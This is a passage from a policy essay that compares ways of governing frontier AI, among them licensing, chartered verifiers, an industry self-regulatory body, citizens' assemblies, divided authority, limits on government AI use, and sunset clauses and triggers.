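None of the four positions requires letting AI choose a republic's goals, but they differ on how much else it should do. People who want elected government to have the final say can accept an AI-written tax schedule if a minister is accountable for it. But their case depends on voters being able to remove the people in charge, and removing a minister who approves whatever the system recommends changes nothing. They therefore have as much reason to worry about officials who can't reject an AI's recommendations as about companies that refuse government demands.

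The difference between choosing goals and carrying them out matters most to people who want to build new institutions. Ball's automated administration depends on that distinction, but the machines in the tax example would still decide whether surgeons or heirs pay more tax. Hall's delegates and Krier's bargaining agents are supposed to follow their users' wishes, which avoids part of the problem, but only where users already have wishes on the matter.

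People who want to fit AI into existing institutions can let it draft a tax schedule and estimate its effects. They also have a reason to keep humans writing some tax laws, because a legislature that no longer knows how to write them has only a formal power to reverse the tax laws AI writes.

The question is hardest for MacAskill, because he hopes that better arguments will win over time, and an AI system might produce the best arguments about what society should aim for. He can welcome its advice and still oppose handing decisions to it permanently, since that would close the choice he wants to keep open. But he can't rule out that wiser people will one day want to let machines decide much more. Keeping the choice open would then mean letting them try, provided their children could reverse the decision.

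## Which institutional arrangements stand up under fast change?

People can reverse a decision about AI only if somebody has the power to overrule whoever made it, and can act before the consequences become permanent. Both conditions are harder to meet when companies release models faster than legislatures pass laws. Five questions help compare the arrangements for governing frontier AI: who decides, who can overrule them, what happens if they abuse their power, how fast the rules can change, and whether the people affected have a say.

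A government could own the leading AI project, or leave development to companies and require a licence before each release. It could charter private verifiers to inspect the companies, or supervise an industry body that writes its own rules. Companies already publish constitutions for their models, and Hall would like a convention to agree on something stronger. A citizens' assembly would put questions to ordinary people chosen by lottery. Several governments and public bodies could also divide authority among themselves.

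| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can overrule them | If they abuse their power | How fast rules can change | Say for those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership or one national project | The executive | The legislature and courts | Voters or legislators must remove officials | Days, by order | Elections |
| Licence before release | A regulator | The president and courts | A refused company can appeal | Months | Elections and public comments |
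| Chartered private verifiers | Verifiers, usually chosen by the companies | The government body that charters them | It can withdraw the charter | Weeks or months | Very little |
| Supervised industry body | A board of industry and independent members | A government agency, then courts | The agency can punish the body or write rules itself | Months, with deadlines | Indirect, through independent members |
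| Company constitution | Executives | The company's own board | Staff and customers can leave | Overnight | Only if the company asks |
| Constitutional convention | Delegates | Whoever ratifies the text | Depends on the text | Years | Depends on who picks the delegates |
| Citizens' assembly | People drawn by lot | Usually the authority that called it | The authority can ignore it | Weeks or months per question | Strong, through a sample |
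| Divided authority | Several bodies, each in its own area | One another | Another body can step in | Fast locally, slow nationally | Strongest on local uses |

Rules can change fastest under a national project or a company constitution, but these arrangements also make it hardest for outsiders to overrule the people in charge. Conventions tend to make that easier, but their rules change more slowly. The more promising designs let one body change technical rules quickly and a slower body correct its decisions.

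### Owning frontier AI or licensing it

A single national project would fully answer Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives, because officials whom voters can remove would run it. But the same officials would build the models, use them and judge whether they were safe. The US Atomic Energy Commission had this problem because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

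State ownership would also leave the government with no outside supplier who could refuse it. One chain of command would control the best systems, which is close to where the coup scenarios start. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) suggests a milder option, public AI infrastructure that exists alongside the companies so that citizens and governments do not depend entirely on the companies. Courts and legislators could then have their own tools instead of relying on ones the executive owns.

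Under licensing, companies keep building models but need approval before they release them. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would create such a system. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That approach has been rough. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Fried recounts in *Who Governs the Machine?* that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order a few weeks later, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to strengthen safeguards and let officials see future models before release. Europeans who relied on the models had no say, and a French government advisory council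 called the episode the "kill switch" it had long warned about.

A licensing statute would at least establish what a company had to prove and where it could appeal, but whether it worked would depend on staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that requiring approval before release is effective only to the extent that the agency can keep pace with every model. Suppose five companies each submit eight models a year, and a team needs six weeks to test one. A team that works 48 weeks a year can test eight, so the agency needs five teams. With only three, it would end the year with 16 models untested. It would then have to hold back products it has no evidence against or approve some without testing them properly.

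### Verifiers and the people who pay them

Ball thinks AI products change too often for drug-style approval. He would rather copy bank supervision, which examines how a company runs its business, not each product. He told Wiblin that private bodies could inspect AI companies under a government charter and issue "matters requiring attention", the notices supervisors use to make a bank fix a weakness.

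In Ball's fuller version, joining is voluntary. A developer that passes a yearly audit gets protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its model, unless the developer has been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful. If a verifier turns out to be negligent, the government can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses the protection. This gives developers a reason to avoid a verifier with a lax reputation. But officials might be reluctant to revoke the licence of a verifier that had certified, say, three of the five largest developers, because doing so would expose most of the industry to lawsuits.

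The main attraction of licensed verifiers is speed. The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Ball worked in 2025, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of fixing technical standards in law. The July version of the bill made verifiers compulsory for the very largest developers, according to a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Verifiers could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk.

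Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026), he compares these verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had a reason to be lenient because they competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated. The government could police the verifiers, but if it had enough expertise to second-guess them, it would have little need for them. A public body could partly fix the conflict of interest by assigning each developer a verifier. The US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings in 2010, but the final law only ordered a study.

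Weil would make developers buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that covers a dangerous company has to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to inspect carefully. American car insurers fund crash tests for the same reason. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, and neither job requires it to evaluate AI models.

This works well for ordinary losses but badly for catastrophes, as Weil admits. Suppose a developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its insurer has $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year. Its premium will therefore reflect only about a hundredth of the expected damage. For this reason, Weil would keep public oversight for the largest risks. He also suggests making all frontier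 developers share the cost of a disaster that any of them causes, as American nuclear operators do.

None of these designs has a track record with frontier AI. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose approval would help a company in court without fully protecting it. A California bill that offered stronger protection failed. A White House group, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. An essay in The Dispatch raises the concern that if private bodies handle oversight, governments have less reason to understand AI or keep in touch with experts, and may gradually lose the ability to step in when private oversight fails.

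### An industry body under supervision

Another model from financial regulation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), has attracted more powerful backers. FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an AI version, and the White House was reviewing a similar plan that the Treasury Secretary had helped develop.

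Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, works out the details that these proposals mostly leave open. Membership would be compulsory for American frontier developers. They would elect some of the board, but independent members would outnumber the elected ones by two or three. The supervising agency could ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the answer was inadequate. Because the industry would rather write its own rules, this gives it a reason to keep updating them. A company could appeal a decision to the board, then to the agency, and then to a federal court.

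A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten to stop paying. The charge would also let the body offer the roughly $1 million a year that Thomas thinks good AI engineers cost, which Congress would never pay civil servants.

Thomas's best argument is that a president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies but could not remove the industry body's board members, because only the board itself could do that. This protection is incomplete because the supervising agency would answer to the president, and Thomas lets it veto new board members and approve the budget and every rule. A hostile president could do a lot with those powers, though less than with direct control of a licensing office.

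Stanger thinks the model repeats Facebook's mistake. In 2020 the company set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the rules on speech without consulting the board. Stanger concludes that a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review. This is a fair warning about a body that the industry founds voluntarily, which is how Thomas would start while waiting for Congress. It applies much less to his final version, because a statute would fix the body's scope and no company could leave.

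### Company constitutions and a convention

Company constitutions have a worse version of Facebook's problem, since there is usually not even a board to bypass. In Free Systems, Hall calls the existing documents "memos written by enlightened leaders". They still have some use, because a company can correct one within days of finding that its model behaves badly, and outsiders can notice when the company breaks a published promise. A legislature can build on this by penalising developers that depart from their published safety plans, although a company can still rewrite its plan first.

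Hall's proposed convention would bring companies, researchers, civil society and governments together to negotiate limits that no company could withdraw alone. He does not explain who would choose the delegates or what would bind a company that did not take part. The delegates of 1787 addressed the second problem by having their text take effect once nine states had ratified it. Only legislatures have an obvious right to ratify a constitution for AI companies. If they ratified it, the convention would be an elaborate way to draft a law, which might still be worthwhile if it produced a text that Congress could not write by itself.

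A convention would also be a poor place to settle technical questions. Its members might spend two years agreeing on a limit that a single discovery then made irrelevant. They would do better to decide who may order a company to stop, who hears the appeal, and how to amend the text.

### Citizens' assemblies and how much power they get

A citizens' assembly can work faster than a convention and represent the public better. Its members learn about a question, discuss it and make recommendations. What happens to those recommendations varies widely, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for this, called the Democracy Levels.

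Rules on whether an AI model may try to persuade its users could be set at any of six levels of public control. At level 0, the company writes them alone. At level 1, the company asks the public for advice and decides how to use it. At level 2, the public process produces finished rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them through a procedure announced in advance. At level 3, the company has no veto. At level 4, a binding process starts automatically when some condition is met, such as plans to release a more persuasive model. At level 5, the public process also controls when and how such processes happen.

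Anthropic had a roughly representative group of Americans propose and rate principles for a model, and later used one clause in training a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues place this process at level 1. They place Facebook's Oversight Board at level 4 for individual posts, where its decisions bind the company, but at level 1 for policy, where it can only advise. Zuckerberg could therefore rewrite the policy without breaking any commitment to obey the board.

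The level measures only how much power the process has. Facebook's Oversight Board can bind the company, but it is not democratic because its members do not represent users. Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the authority can really bind itself, and whether the public knows about the process and accepts it. A badly informed assembly could do more harm if its decisions are binding than if it only advises.

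The most encouraging example is from Taiwan, where in 2024 the digital ministry invited 447 people, chosen through a text-message lottery, to discuss online scams that used deepfakes. Stanger reports that support for forcing platforms to reveal how their algorithms work fell by 27.5 points after participants weighed the trade-offs. Nearly nine in ten wanted platforms to detect and label AI-generated content. Within months the government passed legislation addressing their concerns.

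This was still level 1 on the Democracy Levels, because the government could have ignored the result. In France, for example, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of the 2019–2020 climate convention "without filter", but he immediately rejected three of the 149 and his government weakened many others.

Assemblies cannot decide everything. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for giving up power to them is strongest when a decision seriously affects people who had no part in it and cannot opt out. Releasing a model that could help criminals attack hospitals would meet that test, but setting a chatbot's tone would not, because users can switch to another chatbot. An assembly could decide in advance how much risk to people who cannot opt out is acceptable, and experts could then apply that limit to each new model.

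### Dividing authority

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want no single body to have final authority everywhere. They would follow James Madison's approach to the US Constitution, centralising some powers and spreading others out. They start from the unusual premise that some AI systems now act as a fourth power in society beside people, states and companies, but their institutional advice holds up without that premise.

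At the centre, they suggest an oversight body that can demand documents, duties of loyalty for those who deploy AI, and a ban on AI deciding certain matters, such as criminal sentences or asylum claims. Away from the centre, communities could refuse to have a system used in their area, humans could override AI where the stakes are high, and open, public and private developers would compete.

Local refusal suits some uses of AI better than others. A town can sensibly bar its police from using facial recognition, but it cannot protect itself from a model that helps hackers, because the hackers may live anywhere. Decisions therefore have to be divided between local and wider authorities according to where the harm falls. Somebody also has to settle the cases in between, such as when a hospital network spans ten counties and one of them refuses its use of AI.

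The United States already divides authority over AI to a degree, and the results have been mixed. States passed laws while Congress did not, and a court in California struck down much of the government's actions against Anthropic. But contractors have had to follow conflicting rulings from two courts, and when several bodies share a task, each can blame the others for a failure.

Dividing power by time as well as by place can reduce this drawback. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, but the order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and then go to court. One official could therefore act within hours, but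 others would have to be convinced for the suspension to last. This design seems the best suited to fast change, although it would still depend on judges willing to examine a claim of danger closely.

### Limits on the government's own use of AI

These arrangements mainly restrain companies, but people in all four camps can also support a law limiting what the government itself may do with AI. Elected representatives would make the law, which suits both those who want elected government to decide and those who trust existing institutions. Ball wants such limits whatever form government takes. For those who want to keep the future open, the law would help guard against rulers whom nobody could remove. Rules for AI companies are no substitute for such a law. The July FRONTIER Act, for example, excluded "lawful federal activity" from its definition of catastrophic risk.

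Such a law would have to define surveillance to fit AI. A limit on collecting data would miss much of the problem, since agencies already hold far more than their staff can read. The law would also have to cover searches of existing records, data that agencies buy from companies, and conclusions that a model draws by combining the two. It would have to specify whether "mass" surveillance depends on the number of people scanned or the number sought, since police looking for one suspect may scan every face in a city.

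The terms for weapons are just as hard to define. Fried thinks legislatures, courts and military authorities, not suppliers writing terms of service, should decide what counts as a weapon, what counts as an offensive use, and when a human is meaningfully "in the loop". An officer who has to approve 300 proposed strikes in an hour has 12 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to make the approval a human decision. A 2012 Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not define "appropriate". A statute could be more exact by setting a minimum time for each decision or specifying what the officer must know about a target.

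The ban on AI in sentencing and asylum cases would also need careful drafting. If a judge follows a model's recommendation in 99 cases out of 100, the law has to specify whether that counts as the model deciding. The ban would also have to cover contractors and local police who work with federal data, or agencies could ask them to do what the agencies themselves may not. Emergency exceptions should specify who may grant them and how soon they end.

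Enforcement may be the hardest part, because people seldom know that the government is watching them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that officials had intercepted their communications or would soon do so. A good law would therefore require agencies to record what they ask AI systems to do and give the records to an auditor whom the president cannot dismiss. The Government Accountability Office could be that auditor, since it works for Congress and only Congress can start the removal of its head.

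### How governing AI can damage institutions

Rules on AI can weaken the institutions that make them. Ball told Wiblin that therapists, screenwriters, teachers' unions and others would use a central AI regulator to protect their jobs, with little effect on catastrophic risk. This differs from the usual form of regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the agency that regulates them. These groups have every right to argue for their interests, but a legislature is a better place to do so than a technical agency.

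A narrow remit would help against both kinds of capture, because lobbyists have less to gain from an agency that may consider only catastrophic risks. Thomas's independent majority and his charge on computing power would also help. Chartered verifiers are more exposed to capture, at least while developers choose them. The July FRONTIER Act would have required the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether verifiers were still independent, which might reveal capture but would not stop it.

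Secrecy has already done some damage. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which the government gets up to 30 days of early access to the most capable models. Officials select the models through a classified test, and they sent the detailed rules privately to a handful of companies. Stanger calls the scheme voluntary, while Fried writes that the order requires access. Outsiders cannot read the rules, so they can't easily tell how much choice a company has. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test for bioweapons knowledge could help somebody build one. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who applies the test, the consequences of failing it and how a company can appeal. Companies could likewise publish their own audit reports with dangerous details removed.

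Emergency powers are a third danger, because officials tend to keep them. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn that AI systems brought in during a crisis, such as contact-tracing apps or predictive policing, can become routine when nobody has arranged for them to end. The June order against Anthropic ended quickly, but through a private negotiation in which the government gained access to future models. That gives a president a reason to try the same thing again. The July FRONTIER Act would have ruled this out, as long as courts enforced it, by making its own procedure the only way to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

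Enforcement can also require surveillance. A government would have to watch what people ran on their computers to be sure that nobody used a dangerous model. Ball told Wiblin that officials should accept that some malicious people will get through, because trying to stop every one of them "causes massive government intrusion into private life". Rules that apply to a few developers and data centres require far less surveillance than rules that apply to every user.

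Stanger would ask people to prove their identity only for the most dangerous capabilities and leave the rest open. She would also have operators prove which software their machines run, while making them unable to read what users do. Apple already does this for some of its AI services. These measures reduce the harm but do not remove it, because a list of everyone who has asked for a dangerous capability would be valuable to a government that wanted to watch its scientists.

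### Sunset clauses, review dates and triggers

The designers of any arrangement will get some things wrong. A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, so deadlock ends the power instead of preserving it. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave investigators wide access to business records under section 215 of the Patriot Act, and set the power to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it several times. Until Snowden's leak in 2013, few people knew that it was the basis for the bulk collection of phone records. When the power was next due to expire, in June 2015, supporters could not get a simple extension through the Senate. It lapsed, and a new law the following day restored the power but ended the bulk collection. The power lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress did not renew it.

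The clause did work in the end, but only after people had learned from a leak what they were renewing. A sunset on a secret AI programme would probably fail in the same way unless the law also required regular reports. The effect of a sunset also depends on what expires. A sunset on the power to suspend models protects citizens from an official who wants to keep that power, but if a ban on mass surveillance had a sunset, citizens would lose its protection whenever legislators deadlocked over renewal. One federal draft would have overridden state laws on AI development, with a sunset after three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Stanger would apply sunsets to AI systems too. She imagines a county historical society whose AI assistant shuts down after three years unless the society's board votes to renew it.

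A review date makes people reconsider a rule while it stays in force. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of certain chemicals by the end of the century. It also required the members to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using scientific reports. At the first review they agreed to stop using the chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Two thirds of the members could tighten existing limits without asking every parliament to ratify the change. Without that power, the reviews might have produced little except reports. A yearly review of the computing threshold in an AI law could work in the same way.

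A trigger condition starts an action when something measurable happens, so people don't have to agree on whether to act in the middle of a crisis. American stock exchanges, for example, halt all trading when prices fall far enough. In the flash crash of May 2010, the rule required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, but the index fell by about 9 percent, so trading was not halted. Regulators then lowered the threshold to a 7 percent fall in a broader index. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the new rule halted trading for 15 minutes on four days.

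AI has nothing as easy to measure as a share index. MacAskill would slow development once AI is automating AI research, but the best figures on that automation come from the companies, which would have a reason to report low figures if high ones forced them to stop. Ball would decide which companies to supervise by how much they spend on research and development, because they can deduct that spending from their taxes. A company that understated its spending to escape supervision would have to pay more tax, so it would have less reason to report a low figure.
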